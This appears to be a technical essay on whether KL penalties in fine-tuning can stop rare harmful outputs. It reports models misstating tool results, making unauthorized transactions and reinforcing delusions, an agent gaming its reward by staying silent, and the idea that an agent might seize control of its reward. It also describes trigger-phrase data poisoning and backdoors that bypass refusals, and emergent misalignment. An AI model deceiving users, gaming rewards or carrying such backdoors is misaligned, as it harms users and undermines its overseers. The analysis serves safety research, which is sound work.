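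Three sources give absolute rates. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how often users show signs of distress. Williams and colleagues count failures in ChatGPT's replies across about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. The table converts some of their results to a common scale.

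| Source | What it counts | Rate per 100,000 | Judge | Model's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 10 messages | OpenAI's detection system | Encountered it |
| OpenAI | Signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | 50 messages | OpenAI's detection system | Encountered it |
| Williams and colleagues | Unsafe assistance with self-harm or suicide, GPT-5.4 | 3.7 replies | GPT-5 Thinking | Wrote the reply |
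| Williams and colleagues | Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, GPT-5.4 | 5.2 replies | GPT-5 Thinking | Wrote the reply |
| Williams and colleagues | Misstating or inventing tool results, GPT-5.4 | 206.8 replies | GPT-5 Thinking | Wrote the reply |
| Sharma and colleagues | Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 76 conversations | Claude Opus 4.5 | Wrote the replies; harm unconfirmed |
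| Sharma and colleagues | Signs that such a distortion took hold | 48 conversations | Claude Opus 4.5 | Contributed, on the judge's reading |
| Sharma and colleagues | Severe vulnerability of the user | About 300 conversations | Claude Opus 4.5 | Encountered it |

OpenAI also gives its October figures per user. In a given week, about 0.07 percent of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. The news site The Decoder multiplied these shares by roughly 800 million weekly users and got about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. These figures count people who may be in distress and don't measure how often ChatGPT answered them badly. OpenAI reports only relative improvements in ChatGPT's replies. After an update, replies that fell short of OpenAI's standards became 65 to 80 percent less common,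 depending on the subject.

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such low rates considerably. It also has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. If one message in 10,000 shows real signs of psychosis and a detector is right 99 percent of the time, both on those messages and on the rest, it raises about 100 false alarms for every real case.

The rates from Williams and colleagues are more useful for counting incidents because they measure what the model wrote. At a billion replies a day, 3.7 per 100,000 would come to 37,000 unsafe replies about self-harm or suicide a day. This figure illustrates scale and is not an estimate for ChatGPT as a whole. The sample covers only the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5 models and only users who allow OpenAI to use their data for improving its models. It excludes business accounts, API use, the coding agent Codex and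 conversations with attached files. A model from the same family graded the replies, though OpenAI had validated these graders for earlier system cards.

OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 10 of every 100,000 messages, while Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs in 5.2 of every 100,000 replies. It would be wrong to divide one rate by the other and conclude that the model fails half the people who show such signs, because the dates, models, users and definitions all differ.

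Sharma and colleagues rated the potential for harm because a transcript rarely shows what a user went on to believe or do. Their severe category includes replies that confirm a delusion or supply fabricated information. At their assumed 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 76 per 100,000 gives 76,000 such conversations daily. The 48 per 100,000 in the next row is the rate of actual distortion, which the judge also looked for in conversations with moderate potential, so it is not a subset of the 76. The true number could be higher, since people who act on bad guidance may never return to say so. More than 95 percent of the judge's ratings were within one severity level of a human's, but a one-level error can still confuse a moderate case with a severe one.

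These rates also depend heavily on the subject. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some form of what the study calls disempowerment, which includes handing moral judgments or personal decisions to the AI. The share was below 1 percent for software development, which made up about 40 percent of use. A change in what people ask about could raise the overall rate even if the model stayed the same.

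Many safety figures in system cards cannot be multiplied by traffic to estimate incidents. GPT-6 Astra made unauthorized transactions 4.3 percent of the time in workplace software tests under its usual confirmation policy, but those tests were designed to provoke mistakes, so the rate does not carry over to ordinary use. The same card reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about 53 percent fewer flags for more serious misbehavior than GPT-5.6 Sol. That relative drop cannot be converted into an incident count without GPT-5.6 Sol's rate.

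All the rates in the table are at least tens of thousands of times higher than the base rate in the example. These methods cannot measure much rarer behavior. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says its approach cannot be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Behavior at that threshold would still occur 5,000 times a day at a billion daily messages. Williams and colleagues also checked real GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misalignment and found none. They designed the check to detect any kind that occurred in at least 2.86 of every 100,000 replies, which would be 28,600 a day at the same volume.

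Even the rates of common failures can change a lot with little KL divergence. Misstated or invented tool results rose from 65 per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.2 to 206.8 in GPT-5.4. At a billion replies a day, that increase adds 1.4 million of these failures daily. If GPT-5.2 had been the reference policy and the prompts had stayed the same, the increase would have required a KL divergence of only about 0.001 nats.

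## What would make training raise a rare harmful output

Something in training has to cause a change, even one that adds almost nothing to the KL divergence. This is the main reply to the argument from the small KL penalty, and it is a good one. Making a model a thousand times more likely to end an answer about tax law with a soup recipe would also add about 0.0000059 nats, and nobody worries that training will do this. With harmful outputs, the reward or the examples in the training data can cause the increase.

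### What a penalized reward favors

Suppose the trained policy can assign any probability to any response. The KL-penalized objective is the average of r(y) − β·ln[π(y)/π0(y)] over responses from π, where r(y) is the reward. To find its maximum, define the policy

π*(y) = π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where the constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r(y) = β·ln[π*(y)/π0(y)] + β·ln Z. With this in place of r(y), the objective becomes

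β·ln Z − β·D(π‖π*).

Only the second part depends on π. It is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the optimum. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* reaches the same formula by treating π0 as a prior belief and the reward as evidence.

If every harmful output earns Δr more than every other output, the optimum multiplies the odds of the rare event by exp(Δr/β). With Δr = 1, β = 0.1 and a base rate of one in a billion, the odds rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which gives a rate q of about 0.000022. The KL divergence is about 0.0002 nats. The table gives the optimum for other reward advantages, with the same β and base rate.

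| Reward advantage Δr | Rate at the optimum | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 6.7 million | 0.00000059 | 0.000000014 |
| 1 | 1 in 45,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0000022 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 307 | 0.046 | 0.00033 |
| 2 | 1 in 3 | 6.1 | 0.040 |

The penalty does make a difference here, because without it the optimal policy would produce only the highest-reward responses, however rare they were before. But the rate depends exponentially on Δr/β, so doubling the advantage from 1 to 2 raises an output from a rate that casual testing would miss to a third of all responses. A developer can't tell which row applies without knowing how the reward model would score an output that wasn't in its training data.

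The gains in the last column are tiny except at the bottom. With Δr = 1, the harmful outputs add 0.000022 to the average reward and the penalty subtracts 0.00002, so the optimum is only 0.0000022 higher than the reference policy. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the average over a batch of 1,000 responses has a standard error of about 0.03, some 14,000 times that gain. Overshooting the optimal rate tenfold would lower the average reward, after the penalty, by just 0.00003.

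The objective does just as little to remove the output. If the reward for harmful outputs is 1 lower than for others, the optimal rate is one in 22 trillion, but reaching it improves the objective by less than a billionth. A policy's rate of rare outputs can therefore be far above or below the optimum with almost no effect on the penalized reward. The rate that training produces will depend mostly on side effects of learning other things.

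### Outputs that training never samples

In reinforcement learning, a response must be sampled before it can receive a reward. If a training run generates ten million responses, an output with a probability of one in a billion has about a 1 percent chance of appearing at all. In the other 99 percent of runs, its reward has no direct effect, even if the reward model would have given it the highest score. The formula for π* does not account for this obstacle. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* treats choosing a target distribution and approximating it as separate problems, each of which can fail.

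This is a strong reason to doubt that training will find and amplify any particular rare harm, but a weaker reason to doubt that it will amplify some rare harm. If there are a thousand different kinds of harmful output, each with a rate of one in a billion, about ten harmful outputs will turn up among the ten million samples. Whether training then reinforces them depends on how they score.

Reward can also make an unsampled output more likely through generalization, because a language model uses the same weights for all its responses. The harmful reply described earlier required three unlikely choices, each with a probability of one in a thousand. For example, an agent might skip a confirmation step, use an administrator account and delete files instead of moving them. Each choice appears about 10,000 times in ten million responses, often in harmless work that finishes sooner. If the reward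 makes each choice ten times more likely, and the choices remain independent, the combination becomes a thousand times more likely, rising from one in a billion to one in a million, even though training has probably never sampled it.

This route takes more KL divergence than the minimum. Raising the probability of one choice from 0.001 to 0.01 takes about 0.014 nats, so three take 0.042 nats if every response involves all three. That is about 7,000 times the minimum for the combination, but still less than a hundredth of a 6-nat target. The choices also increase the reward enough to offset the KL penalty, since they save time in thousands of harmless cases. Once the combination reaches one in a million, about ten examples appear in every ten million samples, and the reward model's score for the harmful output itself starts to affect training.

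### When rewards have heavy tails

A reward advantage of 1 or 2 is modest, but if some responses receive rewards in the thousands or millions, a policy can greatly raise its average reward even if it produces them very rarely. Kwa and colleagues analyze this case by writing the reward as true utility plus an error, and show that the outcome depends on whether the reward is heavy-tailed.

Their first theorem concerns any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite average. However large an average someone demands, and however small a KL divergence they allow, another distribution satisfies both requirements. To construct it, choose a threshold t and apply the minimum-cost rescaling to the event "reward above t", raising its total probability to c/t, where c is a constant. The raised event adds at least about c to the average reward at any large t, because it has probability c/t and pays more than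 t. The KL divergence is at most

(c/t)·ln(1/P(r > t)),

where P(r > t) is the original probability of a reward above t. With a heavy tail, ln(1/P(r > t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks toward zero as t increases.

For example, suppose the probability of a reward above t is 1/t³, and training raises it to c/t, with c = 10. When t is a million, the probability rises from 10⁻¹⁸ to one in 100,000. This raises the average reward by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. When t is a billion, the average reward rises by the same amount, but the divergence is 0.0000004 nats. If the original probability instead falls exponentially, as e⁻ᵗ, the divergence stays near 10 nats however large t becomes, so choosing rarer outputs with higher rewards doesn't reduce it.

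The extension to language models requires the reward to depend only on the finished text and each chosen token to lead to one definite next state. Both conditions hold for a chatbot whose software only appends tokens. The second can fail for an agent whose commands act on an unpredictable outside system, and the theorem as stated does not cover that case. Where the theorem applies, the penalized objective has no maximum because Z is infinite for every β.

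If the error in the reward is heavy-tailed and the true utility is light-tailed, some policies can have KL divergence approaching zero and reward approaching infinity, while their true utility ends up no higher than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) restates the danger and derives a limit on the reward that uses a different divergence and doesn't require light tails.

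Light tails can lead to the opposite result. If the error X and the utility V are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper bound, another of the theorems states that the optimal policy's utility grows without limit as β goes to zero. The printed proof appears to assume its conclusion in the last step, but the formula for π* gives a direct argument when the tails are light enough for the optimum to exist at every β. Because exp((X+V)/β) equals exp(X/β)·exp(V/β), the optimum shifts X and V separately, and the increase in error doesn't stop utility from rising.

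### How heavy the tails of reward models are

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model. They also had Llama 2-chat write 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens, each starting from five random tokens, and scored these with Starling.

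The Pythia-based model's rewards on random text looked approximately normal. Starling's rewards on the texts from Llama did too, though with a longer lower tail, and the Hill estimator, a statistic that settles at a steady value when a tail is heavy, never settled for them. Starling's results on random text were ambiguous because the rewards had one outlier and a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, but were still consistent with a light tail. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the Llama texts, since no one would use random tokens as a reference policy.

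Sampling of this kind can easily miss very rare outputs. A set of 16,000 texts has a 95 percent chance of including a given kind of output only if its rate is at least one in about 5,300. The search for high-scoring strings described earlier reached less probable outputs, and the best string it found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. According to the formula for π*, that string poses little danger. It is so improbable under the reference policy that, even if every other response scored only the average, β would have to fall to about 0.0014 before the string made up half of all responses. But the search covered only a small part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge.

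Kwa and colleagues also note that their theorems prove only that bad policies exist. Whether training finds them depends on the course of training. The optimistic result assumes that error and utility are independent, which real reward models seem to violate. A footnote gives a counterexample in which utility is normally distributed and the error is larger when utility is close to average. Keeping only the responses with the highest rewards then selects ones with average utility, even though neither utility nor error has a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues suspect that such dependence explains why training too hard against a reward model lowered true quality in earlier experiments by Gao and others.

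Bounding the reward removes the heavy tail, and many recipes for training reasoning models already do this because their checker marks each answer right or wrong. For tasks with real payoffs, bounding can create a new error. A stock-trading agent with clipped rewards, for example, would receive the same penalty for every loss beyond the clipping limit, however large. Bounding also does not remove the push shown in the table, where a reward difference of 1 between two responses was enough.

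### Low utility and active harm

The theorem in Catastrophic Goodhart describes a model that fails to improve, with true utility falling back to the level of the reference policy. The rare responses with enormous rewards might be nonsense that the reward model scores too highly, and one useless answer in 100,000 is only a nuisance, even at scale.

For expected harm to grow, the responses whose reward is inflated by error must also be dangerous enough to make up for their rarity. Assuming light-tailed utility rules this out, because it prevents rare outcomes from dominating the average. Some of the harms discussed earlier do not fit that assumption. If the severity of harm has a heavy tail under the reference policy, Kwa and colleagues' first theorem applies to severity in place of reward, so there are policies with a tiny KL divergence from the reference policy and arbitrarily large expected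 harm.

A weak KL penalty does not by itself make training favor rare harmful outputs. A reward model trained on human preferences will probably give most recognizable catastrophes low scores. The danger is greater when the reward depends on a result that the harm helps to produce, such as profit or a passed test. An agent rewarded for profit could gain a lot of reward from a rare fraud, and its developer may see only a good average return.

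### Learning rare harm from examples

Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model an output that it would never have sampled on its own, because it raises the log-probability of the text in written examples. A few harmful examples in the data are therefore enough to push the model toward harmful outputs.

Suppose a share a of the examples show the harmful output, and training minimizes the average of −ln π(y) over the examples plus λ times the KL divergence from π0. For small rates, setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives

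a/q = 1 + λ·ln(q/p).

With no penalty, q equals a, and the model reproduces the frequency in the data. If one example in a million is harmful, λ is 0.1 and the base rate is one in a billion, q is about 0.6 in a million, so the penalty prevents about 40 percent of the rise. At λ = 1, it prevents more, but the rate is still over 160 times the base rate. A real network with limited data would not reproduce a one-in-a-million example so exactly. The calculation shows only that a KL penalty of ordinary strength allows much of the increase that training would otherwise cause.

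An attacker can deliberately add training examples that make a harmful output more likely, which researchers call data poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on 6 to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the data, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally without it, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training tokens.

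They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger followed the request. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the training data. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely affected the attack's success. The models still refused when the trigger was absent or slightly altered, and their scores on standard tests hardly changed.

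The experiments used no KL penalty, but the earlier arithmetic for harm on a few prompts suggests that there would be little divergence to penalize. Suppose 250 of 100,000 fine-tuning prompts contain the trigger, and training raises the rate of compliance on those prompts from 1 in 10,000 to 100%. The average KL divergence over all prompts rises by 0.023 nats. In deployment, almost nobody types the trigger, so the behavior could be too rare for any test to detect until the attacker uses it.

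Souly and colleagues did not test whether the behavior survives the safety training that follows pretraining. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean data gradually weakened the effect, and how quickly it did so depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in. Gibberish and German are also easier to teach than a destructive plan. Still, the result weakens the argument that a model has to sample a rare output before training can make it more likely, since an attacker needs only a few hundred poisoned documents.

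### When narrow training spreads

Training can also make harmful outputs more likely when the training examples don't contain them. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with hidden security flaws and found that the models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as suggesting self-harm in reply to an everyday question. They called this emergent misalignment. The weakness of the KL penalty doesn't explain why training would make a rare harmful output more likely. Emergent misalignment is a candidate explanation, because it can produce harmful behavior that nobody rewarded or demonstrated.

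*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions in a model's internal activations that seem to represent a kind of character. When the experimenters removed these directions throughout a narrow fine-tuning run, broad misalignment fell from 27.7 percent of the judged answers to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5 percent. Adding the directions to the original model produced misaligned answers without any fine-tuning. If, as these results suggest, many kinds of harmful output depend on a shared internal feature, training that strengthens the feature could make all of them more likely, including kinds too rare to show up in a test. The experiment did not measure any outputs that rare.

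Other researchers have found that narrow training does not reliably cause emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently across repeated runs in only 2 of 12 open models, and larger models were more susceptible. It appeared late in training, after the model had nearly finished learning the intended task, so stopping early often prevented it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the behavior is brittle and may partly come from surface properties of the datasets and how researchers evaluate answers.

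### A KL penalty tested against emergent misalignment

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of a KL penalty against this kind of push in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on subtly harmful answers in four fields, using 5,400 examples in each, and added λ times the KL divergence from the original model to the training loss. They asked each model 24 versions of eight general questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers for alignment and coherence. For two of the four fields, the table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to these general questions and to held-out questions from the training field.

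| λ | Medical data: general questions | Medical data: medical questions | Security data: general questions | Security data: security questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 19.75 | 51.73 | 26.25 | 16.83 |
| 0.01 | 15.38 | 53.43 | 19.62 | 16.70 |
| 0.03 | 10.25 | 52.53 | 13.79 | 15.13 |
| 0.1 | 1.58 | 35.77 | 2.04 | 6.57 |
| 0.3 | 0.00 | 6.60 | 0.08 | 3.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 2.67 |

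A penalty on an average does restrain harm here. At λ = 0.1, the penalty cut broad misalignment by more than 90 percent in both fields, and with the larger Qwen2.5-32B it cut the rate from 35.4 to 2.5 percent for medical training and from 40.8 to 2.9 percent for security training. This is the best evidence against the claim that KL penalties do nothing about harmful outputs.

The formula for the minimum divergence helps explain why the penalty worked. The untrained 7B model gave misaligned answers to 0.08 percent of the general questions. Raising that rate to 26.25 percent on a given prompt requires about 1.3 nats of divergence, roughly 200,000 times as much as raising a rate from one in a billion to one in a million. A penalty on an average can restrain harm that frequent.

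But the penalty covered only the text of the fine-tuning examples, which did not include the general questions. It reduced broad misalignment indirectly, by changing what the model learned from those examples. At λ = 0.3, much of the reduction came from the model learning less overall, since harmful answers to medical questions also fell, from 52 to 7 percent. At λ = 0.03, the model gave harmful medical answers as often as without the penalty, but broad misalignment was about half as common.

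Strong penalties also reduced performance on some harmless tasks. Kaczér and colleagues trained the model on arithmetic with swapped symbols, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. With ordinary fine-tuning it reached 30 to 38 percent correct, but with a KL penalty of 0.1 it stayed at 0 or 1 percent. The same penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese. In a reinforcement learning test on school mathematics with a smaller model, accuracy was 91 percent without a penalty, 88 percent at β = 0.1 and 61 percent at β = 1, below the model's 66 percent before training.

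The paper gives the penalty's coefficient but not the KL divergence that each run reached, so its results can't be compared with the minimum divergence, which is measured in nats. The main results come from single runs. For legal advice with λ = 0.1, the paper reports a misalignment rate of 2.21 percent in one place and 2.96 percent in another. The protection may also be temporary. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and others in which a KL penalty suppressed broad misalignment, but the misalignment appeared after a little further training without the penalty.

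None of these results measure the rates that matter at a billion queries a day. The percentages move in steps of about 0.04 points, which suggests roughly 2,400 answers per model. A score of zero from that many answers is compatible with a true rate as high as one in 800. Even where the test could detect a difference, the penalty did not always restore the original rate. After security training with λ = 0.1, misaligned answers were about 25 times as common as in the untrained model, although the untrained rate is based on only about two misaligned answers. If training had raised the rate of a one-in-a-billion output by the same factor, the evaluation would not have detected the increase.

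## How the reference model sets the price of a bad output

The minimum KL divergence needed to raise the rate of a rare harmful output from p, its rate under the reference policy, to q depends on p only through a logarithm. It is approximately q·ln(q/p) − q, so dividing p by a thousand adds q·ln(1,000), or about 6.9·q nats. If q is one in a million, that is 0.0000069 nats. The table lists the minimum divergence, in nats, for three values of q as p decreases.

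| Base rate p | Reaching 1 in a million | Reaching 1 in 100 | Every response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 0.0000059 | 0.15 | 20.7 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.0000128 | 0.22 | 27.6 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.0000197 | 0.29 | 34.5 |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 0.0000543 | 0.63 | 69.1 |

For the rise to one in a million to add even 0.01 nats to the KL divergence, p would have to be about 10⁻⁴³⁴⁹. That is roughly the chance of producing one particular 965-token text by picking every token at random from a vocabulary of 32,000. If the base rate were exactly zero, any rise would make the divergence infinite, but a language model's output layer gives every token a nonzero probability.

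A safer reference policy still helps in other ways. For a fixed reward advantage, dividing p by a thousand divides the rate at the optimum by a thousand. Training is also less likely to sample the output and reinforce it. But the first protection is easy to lose, because at β = 0.1, an extra reward advantage of 0.69 for the harmful output cancels a thousandfold reduction in p.

### Where the base rate comes from

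The reference policy is typically a copy of the model frozen after supervised fine-tuning and before any reinforcement learning, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes. Training up to that point has mostly taught the model to imitate text, so how often it produces a given kind of output depends on what the training examples contain and how well the model imitates them.

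Let τ be the policy of the people whose text the model imitates. Imitation training reduces D(τ‖π0), which averages over what those people write. Suppose they would never produce a certain harmful output, but the model produces it with a probability p of one in a billion. Removing that probability would improve the training objective by a billionth of a nat per response, so imitation training puts almost no pressure on p. Harmful examples in the fine-tuning data can raise p further. If they raise it to one in a million, reinforcement learning starts at that rate, and the KL penalty subtracts nothing for staying there.

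Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, point out a related problem. The trained policy and the people being imitated can both be close to the imitator while the trained policy is infinitely far from the people. This can happen because KL divergence has no triangle inequality, the rule that puts two towns within two miles of each other if each is within a mile of a third. In the example, D(τ‖π0) is a billionth of a nat, and training can raise the probability of the harmful output to one in a million while D(π‖π0) is only 0.0000059 nats. But D(π‖τ) is infinite, because π sometimes does something that the people never do.

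### A theorem about imitators

Cohen and colleagues also argue that an ideal imitator cannot give such acts a very low probability in new situations. Their imitator watches trusted people act and predicts their actions using Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of Bayesian prediction that considers every computable hypothesis about how the people choose. A hypothesis whose program is n bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−n), so simpler hypotheses get more weight. After some time, an agent takes over from the people and tries to maximize a utility function U, such as total reward, while keeping its KL divergence from the imitator under a cap.

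Suppose something unprecedented, T, has just happened. For any target v below the best expected utility that the agent could achieve, the theorem states that some policy π exceeds v with

D(π‖π0) ≤ L·ln 2, where L = d + K(U) + K(T) + K(v·π0(h)).

Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something, h is the history so far, and d is a small constant. The paper divides L by ln 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser limit that also holds. The divergence covers the rest of the agent's lifetime, not a single response. L does not depend on how safely the people behaved.

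The proof adds a clause to each hypothesis. For example, the hypothesis that the people always answer honestly becomes the hypothesis that they do so until T happens and then do whatever maximizes U. The clause adds at most L bits, so the new hypothesis starts with at least 2^(−L) times the weight of the original. Both make the same predictions until T happens, so the data cannot change the ratio of their weights. When T happens, hypotheses with the clause have at least a 2^(−L) share of the total weight. The imitator then gives every course of action at least 2^(−L) times the probability that the utility-maximizing policy gives it, so the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the imitator's can't exceed L·ln 2.

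A total of 30 bits corresponds to a weight of about one in a billion and a KL divergence of at most 20.8 nats. The last term in L stays small even though the probability of a long history is a tiny number with many digits, because v can be any convenient value near the optimum. Even if the history has a probability of 10 to the minus one million, about 22 bits and a little overhead can specify a target at least half as good as the best, and each further bit roughly halves the shortfall.

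The agent can also save its whole KL budget by copying the imitator until T happens and switching only then. Cohen and colleagues consider this dangerous because they expect that a capable enough agent's surest way to get near-maximal reward would be to take control of the reward away from people. This expectation is an assumption of their argument, not part of the theorem.

The theorem bounds the KL divergence of a policy that switches every time T happens. For rare harm, the policy switches only with a small probability q, and the divergence is at most d(q‖2^(−L)). If L is 1,000 bits, switching every time could require 693 nats, well over any ordinary KL budget. Switching once in a million times would require at most 0.0007 nats, so an ordinary budget can allow a small chance of a catastrophe even when the catastrophe is too complicated for the theorem to show that it could be likely.

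### Why more data barely helps

A longer record of good behavior does not solve the problem, because the amount of data enters the bound only through K(T). Observing the people rules out a clause only if its event has already happened and they didn't change their behavior. There is always another event that hasn't happened yet, and the simplest one is often easy to describe.

The arrival of a particular time step is such an event. After a trillion steps, specifying the next one adds about 40 bits (28 nats) to the bound, plus some overhead. Doubling the data would add only about 0.7 nats more. Cohen and colleagues prove the stronger result that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Some distant time steps, such as 10¹⁰⁰, have very short descriptions. The stronger result matters less for an agent that runs only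 briefly, since it may never reach such a step, but the logarithmic limit still applies because it concerns the next step.

Solomonoff induction is not computable, so nobody can use it as a reference policy. A real network doesn't weigh every possible program, and it may give these clauses more weight than the theory does, or much less. Cohen and colleagues reply that the ideal describes extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, and that if it fails, developers should be wary of systems that come closer to it. As a practical comparison, they cite self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

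### A teacher that stops talking

Cohen and colleagues ran a small experiment to see whether a real language model behaves at all like the ideal imitator. The reference policy was Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from Mistral, before any fine-tuning for chat. An agent wrote a teacher's lines, and Mixtral wrote the student's replies. A separate model scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

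The experimenters first tried a constant KL penalty per token, but could not find a good value of β. Either the agent found a strategy with so much reward that the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned. They switched to a hard cap on the total KL over the whole conversation, set at 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others. The software enforced the cap as the agent chose each token.

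With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty student reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and empty turns are so short that many fit into one conversation. The agent used much of its budget in the first few turns to start the silence. After that, the transcript was a run of blank lines, which Mixtral itself was likely to continue, so staying silent added little KL. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. A budget of 10 nats was too small for that change or for making every reply empty, but the agent still used almost all of it moving toward silence.

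GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the first model won.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against Mixtral | 11.3 | 4.0 |
| 10-nat agent against Mixtral | 15.3 | 29.0 |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7 | 14.3 |

Cohen and colleagues also doubled the length of the conversations to 512 tokens but kept the total KL budget the same, which halved the average KL per token. The 10-nat agent left about the same share of its turns empty as before, and the 20-nat agent left a larger share empty. The 20-nat agent at 512 tokens had the same average KL per token as the 10-nat agent at 256, but it left a larger share of its turns empty. Once an agent has used KL divergence to change its behavior, the change can last for the rest of the episode, so they advise developers to watch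 total KL divergence instead of the average per token.

This early result, from a model that is now old, supports the claim that a reference model can give simple, unhelpful behavior more probability than people would. Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations of this kind has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the agent is more than 10 nats from human behavior while staying within 10 nats of Mixtral. But nobody checked the training data, and the inference holds strictly only if the agent is always silent, which the 10-nat agent was not. The experimenters also discarded one of the four 10-nat runs because that agent earned much less reward.

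The experiment did not test the theory's assumption that policies with near-maximal reward are simple in general. It also made a harmless behavior common instead of making a catastrophic one slightly less rare. In the peer-reviewed version, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) claim only that the formal results are "plausibly relevant in practice". There seems to be no published replication with a stronger model.

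In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, some commenters question whether an AI should stay close to human behavior at all. One objects that the approach works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another argues that rewards generalize further than behavior does, since one could reasonably reward a cure for malaria even if no person would take the steps that led to it. Any strong reference policy has this drawback, but it is more about how useful the agent can be than whether the theorem is right.

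A third comment suggests also applying the KL penalty to summaries of the text, because a strange conversation should have a strange summary. With the same reference policy, this would not raise the minimum KL divergence, because the divergence between summaries cannot exceed the divergence between the full texts (the data-processing inequality). It could help if the penalty on summaries had a much larger β, or if a separate reference model for summaries gave strange ones a lower probability than Mixtral does.

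### An imitator that asks for help

The paper's remedy is a more cautious reference policy, taken from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). That policy is an imitator designed to underestimate how likely each action is. It keeps a set of plausible models of the people it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any model assigns. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person to choose.

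Suppose two models are plausible. One gives three actions the probabilities 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and the other gives them 0.6, 0.39 and 0.01. The cautious imitator takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, which are 0.6, 0.3 and 0, and asks for help the other 10 percent of the time. If the third action deletes the company's records, the imitator never takes it, because one plausible model gives it a probability of 0.

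A parameter α determines which models count as plausible. The imitator ranks the models by their current weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the total weight of that model and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true model, the true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1−δ. While the true model is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the people do. Any policy within b nats of the imitator is then also within b nats of the people, so the failure of the triangle inequality no longer matters. An action that the people would never take has a base rate of exactly zero, so no finite KL budget allows it.

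But the guarantee only makes the imitator as safe as the people it imitates. If they would cause the harm once in a billion responses, through error or malice, the cautious imitator may do so at the same rate, and raising that rate would add as little to the KL penalty as before. The remedy corrects only probabilities that are too high because the imitator is uncertain.

Answering requests for help could also take a lot of work. In a toy problem in which the imitator recommends restaurants to a travel agency's clients, it asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 time steps, most of which needed no recommendation, and the agency lost no clients. In general, the theory guarantees that the sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities is finite, so the probabilities must approach zero but can do so slowly. A probability that fell as t^(−0.4) would meet this condition and still be about 0.00025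 after a billion steps. At a billion queries a day, that probability would mean about 250,000 requests for help a day.

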